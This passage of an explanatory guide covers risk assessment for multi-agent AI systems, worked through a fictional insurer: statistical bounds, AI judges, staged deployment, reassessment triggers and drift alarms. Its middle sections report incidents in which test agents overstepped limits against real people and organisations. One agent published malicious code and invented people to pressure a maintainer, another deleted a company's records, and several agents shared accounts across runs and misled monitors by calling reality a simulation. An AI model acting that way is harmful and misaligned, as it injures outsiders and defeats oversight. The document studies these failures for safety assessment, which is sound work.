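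A more realistic simulation avoids some of these problems but is harder to calibrate. The staff have to decide how many complaints are false, how often customers reply and how long the file search takes. If they guess, the simulated insurer may look convincing but behave differently from their own. They could run a past month's requests through the simulation and compare the simulated credits with the real ledger. A close match would support the estimate for ordinary credits, but it would provide little evidence about leaks if none happened that month.

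### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose each run fails with probability *p*. The chance that *r* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*r*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*r* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *r* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*r*.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at that rate, with 10,000 runs a day |
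|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If a payments agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. An agent that gets one credit in a hundred wrong would still pass all 300 runs about 5% of the time. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the runs can't rule out any lower rate. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

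These figures assume that the runs are independent. If the staff invent only 30 customers and use each one ten times, and the failure depends entirely on the customer, they have 30 independent runs and a bound of about 10%.

The calculation also assumes that every run comes from the same system. If staff reword an instruction or add a tool, the old runs no longer count towards the bound unless there is good reason to think the change can't affect the failure in question. Anthropic's experiments show that a small change can matter a lot. Its researchers replayed a run in which a model was attacking systems outside its task. Without a reminder of the task's limits, the model never stopped immediately. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder came at the end of its input, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

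### Red teams and AI judges

Testers could need tens of thousands of ordinary runs to see a rare failure once. Reid and colleagues instead recommend red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. Besides injecting faults into a simulation, a red team at the insurer could give two agents contradictory goals, withhold a fact that one of them needs, or add an agent that lies. The red team should work independently of the developers, who have a launch date to meet and little incentive to find failures.

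Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen in ordinary use. If the team causes a leak in 12 of 20 attempts, the estimated success rate for that kind of attack is 60%, but assessors still have to estimate how often anyone will try it. Even if all 20 attempts fail, a more inventive attacker might succeed.

When a language model judges the transcripts, its mistakes can distort the failure rate. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures but also flags 2% of good runs. If 100 of 10,000 runs are failures, it flags 90 of them and 198 good runs. The 288 flags suggest a failure rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. Staff who know the judge's error rates can correct this:

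(0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01

People must check some of the verdicts to measure those error rates. A random sample of 200 transcripts would contain only about two failures, too few to tell whether the judge catches 90% of failures, so the staff need to add transcripts with known failures. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than a single rate from an AI judge, because comparisons depend less on whether the judge is too strict or too lenient overall.

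Agents' written reasoning can also mislead a judge. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in a serious incident because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When the researchers removed this reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But in another incident, the monitor caught the problem only because the model wrote about the harm it had done. The insurer's staff could run the judge on each transcript twice, with and without the agents' reasoning.

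### Four stages of exposure

No single test is valid in every respect, so Reid and colleagues advise assessors to increase the system's exposure to the real world in four stages.

| Stage | At the insurer | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and probing | Simple invented cases | Cheap early evidence of how the agents treat each other |
| Sandboxed testing | The full system with realistic cases and no outside connections | Realistic limits, tools and workloads |
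| Pilot | A few real customers, with a clerk checking the agents' work | Real behaviour from customers and real consequences, on a small scale |
| Full deployment with monitoring | All customers, with checks for known failures and a way to report new ones | Rare cases, long histories and the full workload |

Each stage also tests the predictions of the one before it. If the simulation predicted that credits would be wrong in 1% of cases and the rate in the pilot is 4%, the staff should find out why before they expand the pilot. The same error in the simulation may have distorted their other estimates.

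Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that developers still need tests before deployment but should rely more on staged deployment and live monitoring.

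A closely supervised pilot can make a system look better than it is. Suppose the insurer's agents handle 1,000 credits in a pilot and get ten wrong, and the clerk catches nine. Staff who count only the wrong credits that reach customers will report an error rate of 0.1%. Once the clerk stops checking, the rate will be 1%, or two wrong credits a day at the insurer's usual volume of 200 a day.

Counting the clerk's corrections would fix that estimate, but corrections can also prevent later errors. If the clerk deletes a false note from the shared folder, nobody finds out whether the other agents would have relied on it. The staff could let the agents finish a sample of real cases without corrections, holding back payments and emails until a person has checked them. They could then reduce supervision gradually and watch for coordination problems.

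### Tests that reached real people

The stages are supposed to keep early failures away from the public. They failed to do so in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

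AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, which meant they didn't have to break out of the test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the information they needed. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

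The behaviour began on 25 July. Nobody noticed until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual network traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models had no such incidents in 44 runs combined. At about nine runs per model, the 95% upper bound on each model's failure rate is roughly 28%, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence of safety.

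The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. AISI was testing the agents separately, but a public website connected them, much as the package service did at OpenAI.

In four incidents involving seven test runs, Anthropic's agents reached the internet because a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model had been told it had no internet access. An outside partner had built all the tests.

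| Model | What it did outside the test | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, and entered a security company's database | The package site removed the package within an hour, and the session later timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | The company's system stopped responding |
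| An internal research model | Broke into an outside system | The model stopped when it recognised that the system was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system and read one person's private information | The model used up its budget of text |

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often called the real internet a simulation. It later concluded that their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

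The gap between answers and actions was wider still in replays of the AISI incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With more of this information, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every replay. Only asking an agent about a rule therefore has poor construct validity as a test of whether it will follow the rule. The insurer's payments agent might state the credit limit correctly when asked and still exceed it at work.

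### Designing a test that can go wrong safely

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that containment failed in different ways in these cases, but he sees a lack of monitoring as their common failure. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. It has since tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during runs and changed how it designs tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work.

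AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is adding checks that agents can solve the task by the intended route. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Telling the model "you have no internet access" doesn't ensure this. Before their first run, the insurer's staff should send a harmless message from inside the sandbox to an outside address they control and check that it doesn't arrive.

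An agent also needs a way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and could no longer solve the task. It tried to end the run, but the command failed because of another configuration mistake. It tried to give up seven more times, and the run ended only when its budget ran out.

None of Anthropic's pre-release tests had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. This was a gap in content validity. Anthropic has added such a test and is working on others with thousands of turns and several agents.

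Finding past failures was difficult too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It later discovered that it had missed some runs with internet access, and these contained the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts in the first search, so a random sample of 300 would have had only about a 1.3% chance of including one. But four of the six came from repeated runs of the same test, so the rate in that test was much higher.

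### Choosing a safety factor

Experts disagree about how much such incidents reveal about ordinary use. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American. She is more worried about people who deliberately give capable agents dangerous tools. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, sees the incidents as a sign of a stubborn problem because similar behaviour has appeared in several companies' models. Anthropic's later simulations give his view some support. In ordinary software and data tasks that agents couldn't finish within their limits, Mythos 5 tried to get past those limits in 59% of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 never did, so the problem may be easier to reduce than Hobbhahn fears, at least in this kind of test.

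Reid and colleagues suggest a safety factor to allow for the difference between a simulation and real use. If a failure occurs at rate *p* in the simulation, the assessor plans for a rate of *p* × *n*, where *n* is the safety factor. With a simulated error rate of 0.5% and a factor of 4, the insurer would plan for 2%. The factor should be larger when the assessor has less confidence in the simulation, but Reid and colleagues don't give specific values.

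If a test finds no failures, multiplying the observed failure rate by the factor still gives zero. After 300 clean runs, the staff should instead apply the factor to the upper bound of 1%, which gives 4%. Even then, the result covers only failures that the simulation could have produced, which excludes any involving the email tool, because the test left it out.

The best justification for a value of *n* is a past comparison between a similar simulation and real use. Suppose the staff found 10 wrong credits in 2,000 simulated cases and 20 in the first 1,000 real ones. The real rate was four times as high, but with so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2 to 9. The staff could reasonably use 4 for small losses and 9 for serious ones, as long as the failure and the system are similar to those in the comparison. Without such data, *n* is a judgement, and the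 staff should check whether a different value would change their decision.

A factor above 1 can also be wrong. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs in the original AISI test. In 100 simulated scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues built to study the same behaviour, it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The scenarios began with a summary of failed attempts, which may have made drastic methods more likely. Anthropic's simulation used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The two simulations' rates differ much more for Mythos 5.1, at 0.3% and 33%. Both rates could be right because they measure different actions, but no single factor could turn both into a forecast.

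If agents notice that they are being tested, the results can overstate or understate the harm they would do in real use. Agents may do more harm than they otherwise would if they think nobody real can get hurt. In every run of Anthropic's simulation with severe harm, a model correctly treated at least part of its surroundings as fake. But agents may behave better than usual if they suspect that their alignment is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of the AISI scenarios. Newer Claude models raised it much more often and also attacked less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment.

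The insurer's staff can look for this problem by comparing runs where agents mention a test with runs where they don't. A large difference would be a reason to trust the pilot more than the simulation. A small difference would be only mildly reassuring, since an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it.

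## Reassessing risk when the system changes

A safety factor allows for differences between the test and real use at the time of the test, but not for anything staff add later. Suppose the insurer reviews its assessment every January. If staff give the intake agent its email tool in February and add the notes folder in March, the system can then leak claim files for ten months before the next review. On average, a change waits six months for an annual review. Monthly reviews would cut the wait to about two weeks, but most would find nothing new, and two weeks is still long enough for a serious leak because an agent can email a whole archive in an afternoon.

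*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) warns that an update to a model, tool or code can make an assessment obsolete soon after the assessors finish it. Narayanan and Nagaraj add that a bank's usual inventory of models lists inputs, outputs and validation status as fixed. But an agent chooses many of its inputs while it runs, and a supplier can replace its underlying model without any action by the bank.

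### Four things to settle in advance

The alternative is to reassess when the system changes. The insurer needs a baseline, a list of changes that trigger reassessment, a rule for how much of the assessment to redo, and someone with authority to pause the system.

The baseline is the dated record that every assessment needs, plus permissions, instructions and a fingerprint of each file. It should also record ordinary behaviour, such as how many notes the agents write per case, so that assessors can recognise an unusual month. Narayanan and Nagaraj keep such a record in machine-readable files, so that every edit to an agent's settings starts a new check.

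| Trigger at the insurer | How the staff notice it | First response |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gains a tool or permission | Someone edits the settings | The change waits for the assessors |
| One agent starts reading what another writes | Logs and a monthly marker test | Staff close the channel |
| The supplier changes the model | An automatic version check | The agents stay on the old version or stop |
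| Somebody rewords an agent's instructions | The fingerprint no longer matches | The agent stops until someone approves the wording |
| Behaviour leaves its usual range | Alarms on the logs | A person looks within a day |
| The assessment expires | A date in the baseline | Staff repeat the tests of ability |

The staff write next to each finding what it depends on, so they can tell how much to redo after a change. When part of the system changes, they redo the findings that depend on that part and keep the rest. If the model is replaced, for example, they measure the intake agent's error rate again but keep the result of the marker test of the notes folder. If nobody can say whether a finding depends on the changed part, the staff should redo it.

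A named person must have the authority to pause the system before anyone knows the cause of a problem. Reid and colleagues propose letting reviewers stop an agent, revoke its tools or roll back pending actions. Without these powers, reviewers can approve actions but have no way to intervene.

### What old logs can settle

Redoing tests is expensive, and the insurer already has months of logs. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out how much of a change's risk an organisation can establish from such logs before the change goes live. They describe the system with a four-part specification, (*E*, *ℓ*, *K*, *C*):

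- *E*, execution: everything that runs, including the agent, its environment, any state it shares with other agents, and any sign by which it could recognise a test
- *ℓ*, consequences: which outcomes count as a loss, such as harm, cost or a failed task
- *K*, records: what the log keeps from each step
- *C*, admissible changes: which parts someone may replace, when, and using what information

*K* and *C* are additions to conventional risk analysis. They matter because the risk of a change depends on the record so far. For a change κ and a record *r*, it is

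*q*(*r*) = ρ(the losses under κ, given *r*)

where ρ is whatever summary the organisation cares about, such as the probability of harm or the average cost. Often the log doesn't determine *q*. Several accounts of how the system works may fit the same log and predict different losses, and the organisation can then claim only the range of values that fit.

Suppose the insurer wants a stopping gate on outgoing email. A monitor scores each message for risk, and the gate ends the case at the first score above a threshold. The staff replay 1,000 old cases, 20 of which ended with an agent disclosing private information, and look in each for the first point where the gate would have acted differently from the old system.

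The gate would never have fired in 950 cases, so these would have gone exactly as logged, with 8 disclosures. It would have stopped the other 50, which contain 12 disclosures. If the log records when each disclosure happened, the staff might find that 2 of the 12 came before the stop. The gate would then have prevented the other 10, leaving 8 + 2 = 10 disclosures, or 1% of the 1,000 cases. If the log records only that a disclosure happened at some point in the case, the total could be anywhere from 8 to 20, and the staff can promise only that the rate would be at most 2%.

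They also have to state what value they assign to a stopped case, because the old log contains none. Zhao and colleagues count a stopped case as a failed task with no further harm. At the insurer, the failed tasks would be 50 customers waiting for a person to reply.

A retry gate is harder to assess. It refuses the risky message and lets the agent try something else, and the staff can't tell from old logs what the agent would try. Two of the 50 cases already contain a disclosure, and the other 48 could end either way, so the total is between 10 and 58. The staff can narrow this range by restoring the system to the moment of refusal in each of those 48 cases and running it from there.

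Replay assumes that nothing else changes at the same time and that the agent does not know about the gate before it acts. When the researchers announced a gate in the agent's instructions, the agent abandoned 181 of 400 runs, more than replay had predicted.

### The experiment with two gates

Zhao and colleagues tested this on an agent that typed commands into an isolated computer. They defined harm as carrying out a command that broke a written policy. They logged 7,200 runs without a working gate and used the log to assess two retry gates. They decided beforehand to approve a gate only if, with 95% confidence, the harm rate was at most 25% and the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks.

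| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the gate blocks something | 14% | 41% |
| Harm according to the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm after rerunning the blocked cases | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Decline | Approve |

The researchers could not decide on either gate from the log alone. The reruns let them decide on both, with 15% of the agent calls that testing both gates live had taken. This figure overstates the savings, because the live test was larger than necessary. A live test just large enough would have taken about twice as many calls as the reruns. If the researchers had taken the shortcut of treating each refusal as a stop, they would have put gate 1 at 24.45%, just under the ceiling, and approved a gate that failed the live test.

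The information in the log also made a large difference. On 300 runs, the researchers could certify that a stopping gate kept harm below 6.4% when the log recorded the timing of each harm, but only below 15.9% when it didn't. Nobody can add the timing afterwards, so the insurer should decide what to log long before it knows which change it will want to assess.

Replaying logged runs did not help assess a new model. Given the same inputs, the old model reproduced all 99 logged runs and the new model reproduced none, so any estimate for the new model would have required new runs from the first step. Old logs are least useful when a supplier upgrades the model, which is also the change that invalidates the most findings.

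In another test, closer to a multi-agent setting, one agent worked for up to seven steps and a second then took over its files. The second agent did harm in 17.8% of runs when tested from a clean start, but in 11.5% of live relays. Starting it from a saved copy of the first agent's files gave a rate close to the live one, 11.8% to 11.9%. Both agents broke the policy in four times as many relays as would be expected if their failures were independent. This is weak evidence about larger groups, since the relay joined two copies of one agent, and all the models came from one open family and weren't trying to evade oversight. But it is a good reason to test an agent with the files other agents have actually left it.

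### Drift in an agent's reasoning

Some changes happen without anyone proposing them, so there is nothing to replay. Narayanan and Nagaraj let software change an agent's status when another agent it depends on fails, when the supplier releases a new model version, or when the agent's written reasoning drifts.

To measure drift, they turn the text of each piece of reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. The average over at least 500 approved runs is the baseline for the riskiest agents. They compare it with the average of the latest 100 runs:

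drift = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two averages

The drift is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction. If it exceeds a threshold δ, a person reads a sample of the agent's reasoning while the agent keeps running. If it exceeds 1.5δ, the software quarantines the agent and blocks the agents that depend on it.

A drift threshold will be too low if it is based on the distance between two halves of the 500 approved runs. The real comparison is between averages of 500 and 100 runs, and an average of 100 is noisier than an average of 250. The expected drift from noise alone is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the halves and 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 for the real comparison, which is 50% higher. With vectors of 128 numbers, the noise varies so little between comparisons that this difference puts nearly every healthy agent over the threshold. A threshold meant to give a 5% false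 alarm rate gave a rate of about 90%. Drawing random samples of 500 and 100 from the approved runs, to match the real comparison, fixes the problem.

With the corrected threshold, the simulation correctly separated ten healthy agents from seven drifting ones. The test was easy because the vectors were artificial and the drift was so large that every affected agent scored between 3.3 and 8.3 times the threshold. Averaging also makes rare events hard to detect, since one leak among 100 ordinary cases barely changes the average. The researchers treat drift only as a reason to investigate.

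### Alarms for unplanned growth

The insurer's staff can watch for growth more directly. The simplest alarms go off when something happens for the first time, such as an agent opening a file that another agent wrote, calling a tool it has had for months but never used, or sending email to a new kind of address. A single event triggers them, so they need no statistics. Reid and colleagues suggest giving overseers a live view of how information moves between agents, which would let them see a new path on the day it opens.

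Message volume is harder to interpret because it rises with the number of customers, so the staff should count notes per case. If the agents usually write three and begin writing six, they may have started using the folder for something new, or the month's claims may just be complicated.

Any alarm on a rate trades false alarms against delay. Suppose clerks check each day's 200 credits after they are issued and normally find that 1% are wrong, or 14 a week. By chance alone, the count reaches 21 in about 5% of weeks. If the error rate doubles, it reaches 21 in more than nine weeks out of ten. A weekly alarm set at 21 would usually catch the doubling within a week and give two or three false alarms a year. A daily alarm set at five wrong credits would catch it in about three days on average, but would give about 19 false alarms a year. The weekly alarm is good enough for £20 mistakes. No delay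 is tolerable for the claim files, so a single planted claim number in an outgoing email should stop all email at once.

False alarms add up across agents. Three agents, each checked for drift once a day at a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce about 55 false alarms a year. If real drift occurred four times a year, roughly one alarm in fifteen would be real, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms tend to dismiss the real ones too. Reid and colleagues recommend capping the number of cases per reviewer and mixing known failures into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

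A correct alarm may not reach the people who need it. OpenAI staff noticed the agents' message board in May and June 2026, but the people who restarted testing in July didn't know about it. Every open alarm should therefore appear on the form a manager signs before restarting anything, and alarms that nobody resolves should escalate. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's design, the software treats a mild drift alarm as serious if nobody resolves it within 2 days for the riskiest agents, or within 5 or 14 days for the others.

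### Risk scores across versions

Published risk scores measure different things, so a score that rises after a change is a less convenient trigger for reassessment than it looks. Narayanan and Nagaraj rate an agent's design, *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) rates each action before the agent takes it, and Ghosh and colleagues rate the results of repeated tests.

| Method | What gets a score | Scale | Effect of a change |
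|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | An agent's potential impact, autonomy and tools | Up to 38, in three tiers | A new tool adds points |
| Satta Chiris and Mishra | One action in its context | 0 to 100 | Different circumstances change the score |
| Ghosh and colleagues | The outcome of a fixed test at one point in the system | 0 to 1 | The same test gives a different result |

The design score is 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tools, with impact from 1 to 10, autonomy from 1 to 5, and tool points capped at 20. The cap stops an agent with sixty harmless search tools from ranking as dangerous, but it also reduces the effect of real changes. The insurer's intake agent, with an impact of 3, full autonomy and one read-only tool worth half a point, scores 9.2. Sending email is irreversible and adds 5 tool points, which raises the score to 11.2, still within the lowest-risk tier, which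 ends at 15.2. The agent changes tier only if someone realises that it could now expose claim files and raises its impact as well, so the score doesn't help them discover that risk.

AURA takes a weighted average of an action's risk along dimensions such as privacy, consent and reversibility. In its sample bands, software automatically approves actions that score below 30 out of 100 and refers those above 60 to a person. Suppose an email scores 1, the maximum, on privacy and 0.1 on each of four other dimensions, all weighted equally. The average is (1 + 0.4)/5 = 0.28, or 28 out of 100, so the software would approve the email. Satta Chiris and Mishra also calculate how unevenly the risk is spread, and recommend a closer look when a low average hides an outlier. The insurer would need to make that check compulsory.

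AURA also stores its scores and reuses them for matching actions, which saves time but is risky after a change. It would reuse the old score for replying to a customer after the notes folder is added, unless somebody has listed the folder as part of the context. The staff should delete stored scores whenever a trigger fires. The paper illustrates the method with one invented case, a web agent filling in a sign-up form, and doesn't test whether high scores predict harm.

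Ghosh and colleagues, at NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, have the most useful method for comparing versions because it tests behaviour. They define fixed test scenarios for a research assistant, insert hostile text at a chosen point, and score the output of each later stage. They insert the text directly, so that, for example, a change to the document search doesn't affect the test of the summariser. They ran 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each, repeated each attack five times, and scored three stages, for a total of 6,930 measurements. A firm can rerun the same set on every version and see which stage got worse. Like any test built on known failures, the set can miss new ones. The assistant also followed a fixed sequence of steps, so the insurer's freer agents would probably need more scenarios.

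### When an assessment expires

Even if the staff change nothing themselves, models keep improving, both the supplier's next one and those that attackers use. An assessment that says "no agent could do this" should therefore carry an expiry date. Suppose the relevant ability doubles every *D* months and is now smaller than the dangerous level by a factor of *M*. After *t* months it has grown by 2^(*t*/*D*), and it reaches the dangerous level when 2^(*t*/*D*) = *M*. Taking logarithms gives

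*t* = *D* × log₂(*M*)

The best-known measure of capability growth is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is measured in hours of human expert work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models now manage tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

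Suppose the insurer's staff believe a skilled person would need four working weeks to get round their email check. The margin *M* is then 4, and the assessment lasts 3.6 × 2 = 7.2 months.

| Margin *M* | Lasts, if the ability doubles every 3.6 months | Lasts, at the older rate of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 4 | 7.2 months | 14 months |
| 8 | 10.8 months | 21 months |
| 10 | 12.0 months | 23 months |

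At the older rate, which METR (2026) gave for 2019 to 2025, an annual review was safe with a margin of about 3.3. An annual review now needs a margin of ten to be safe.

The current time horizon is less certain than its growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a plausible error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. For the insurer, a 10% error in *D* changes the result by about three weeks. A factor of 2.3 in the horizon changes it by 4.3 months, so the assessment could stay valid for 2.9 to 11.5 months. The staff should use 2.9 months for the claim files. An attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a 50% success rate, which shortens the period further.

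The trend may also be the wrong one for the ability being assessed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity and have answers that a program can check. Models do worse at work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% reliability, estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as the tasks that models complete in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If he is right, relying on METR's trend would lead the insurer to reassess ordinary claims handling far too early, which costs money but harms nobody. Getting round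 a software check is much closer to the tasks METR uses, so the short doubling time is the sensible choice for that ability.

*D* can also shrink. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's November estimate that Anthropic's scores on a benchmark index had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though the cause is uncertain. The 3.6-month figure may already include some of this speedup. Dividing that figure by 1.9 anyway gives a pessimistic case in which the insurer's 7.2 months become 3.8.

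The rule fails when an ability jumps abruptly, because its formula assumes smooth growth. The insurer's agents improve only when the supplier swaps the model. A firm that upgrades once a year gets a tenfold increase in a day, so it should compare the margin with the whole jump before it upgrades. The formula suits new tools even less, because they can add an entire ability at once. The insurer's agents could not leak claim files until the insurer had both an email tool and a shared folder, and no doubling time describes that change. The assessment is therefore valid until its expiry date at the latest, and any trigger may end it sooner.

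A developer can also set a trigger based on growth it expects. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Like the expiry calculation, this kind of trigger lets the company prepare before the ability arrives. However, outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and METR published its study of Anthropic's progress only with heavy redactions. The insurer could write a similar trigger, such as "we expect the next model to halve our margin", but it should also write down what would count as evidence for it.

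### The insurer's three changes

Here is what would have happened if the insurer had used this procedure from the first day.

| Change | What still holds | What the staff redo | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email tool | Accuracy of the file search, permissions of the other agents | The closure, the hazard analysis of sending email, runs of the whole system | Approve, with a condition |
| Notes folder | The version check, the list of tools | The map, the closure, the marker test, runs with a full folder | Pause, then approve a divided folder |
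| New model | The map, permissions and marker test | Every test of behaviour, singly and as a group | Stay on the old version until the new one passes |

The request for an email tool triggers a reassessment, as any new tool does. The updated closure includes the leak under the cruder rules but not yet under the more precise ones. The staff approve the tool for replies to the customer whose case is open, on condition that nobody creates a channel from the records agent back to the intake agent. They add the creation of such a channel to the list of triggers. Old logs are of little use here because the new tool appears in the agent's input from the first step, so the agent may behave differently even when it sends no email.

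A few weeks later, the notes folder breaks the condition, and the manager pauses the change. The agents still need somewhere to keep track of long cases, so the staff divide the folder and remove the intake agent's access to the part where the records agent writes. Then they repeat the marker test. They run the trial with a folder full of realistic notes because an empty one would hide the problem, much as the clean start misled Zhao and colleagues.

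The new model doesn't change the map, but it invalidates nearly all earlier measurements of behaviour. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend the affected agents, discard the drift baseline and readmit each agent only after it passes its tests again, with no exceptions for the two riskier tiers. The insurer would then have three suspended agents and no claims service. If the supplier keeps the old version available for a while, the insurer's staff can test the new one in parallel and then introduce it to customers in stages. Otherwise, the insurer needs people ready to handle claims by hand. It should find out whether the old version will stay available before signing the contract.

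### Approving plans, or training an apprentice

This procedure works when somebody can list the system's changes. Reid and colleagues point out that it works poorly for a general-purpose agent, because nobody can list its activities in advance. Many firms respond by restricting the agent until it fits the old form, and many agents never get beyond a trial. The researchers raise two other possibilities. The agent could submit its plans for approval, or the firm could treat it like an apprentice and give it more freedom as evidence of good work builds up.

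Having a person approve an agent's plans works for rare, serious actions. For example, a reviewer can read a plan to email 400 customers and refuse it. This is impractical for routine work, because reviewing 200 credits a day at three minutes each would take ten hours, and tired reviewers approve almost anything. The agent may also depart from an approved plan for what looks like a good reason, so the payments software would have to enforce the plan's limits.

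The apprentice model suits frequent, small and reversible actions. The insurer's agent issues 3,000 credits in 15 days. If none is a mistake, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.1%, and the manager could reasonably raise the limit from £50 to £75. But the record applies to only one version of the agent. Unlike an apprentice who has learned a new skill, a new model may share nothing with the old one except its name, so its record starts again from zero. The apprentice model also doesn't work for rare harms. Three months without a leak covers about 18,000 cases, which gives an upper bound of one leak in 6,000 cases, and at 200 cases a day that could still mean one leak a month.

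Reid and colleagues also object that nobody can sanction an AI or hold it answerable. An employer trusts an apprentice with the till partly because an apprentice who cheats can lose the job. The objection is right, but it weakens the comparison with people more than the case for gathering evidence. A bridge can't be held answerable either, yet engineers extend its service life based on its inspection record, and the engineer who signs the extension is answerable if it collapses. Similarly, the claims manager at the insurer who raises the limit to £75 should sign for it by name, for one model version, with an expiry date.

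## Assessment across organisations

The claims manager can sign for the payments agent because the insurer owns it, keeps its logs and can switch it off. Nobody at the insurer can sign for another firm's agent. In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues therefore sort multi-agent systems into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two of the agents share.

| Tier | Who can see the connections | Who can test the whole | Who can act on the result |
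|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | That organisation | That organisation | That organisation |
| Federated: several organisations accept shared rules | Each sees its own side, and the operator of a shared platform may see what crosses it | The members together, if they have a shared test environment | Each member for its own agents, and the platform for access and shared limits |
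| Open: no rules bind everyone | Nobody sees more than a part | Nobody, though a firm can test its agents against invented strangers | Each firm, for its own agents only |

The tier depends on where an organisation deploys its agents, not on how capable they are. Even two departments of one company can form a federated system if each governs its own agents.

### The repairer's agent

Suppose the insurer connects its agents to a boiler repair firm's agent. The repairer's agent reports the date each job was finished, and the payments agent gives the customer £50 if that date is late. The repairer counts a job as finished when the engineer leaves the house, but the insurer counts it as finished when the customer confirms that the boiler works. One boiler breaks down again the same evening, the engineer takes two weeks to return, and the customer gets nothing for the delay. Both agents followed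 their instructions, and both firms' logs look normal.

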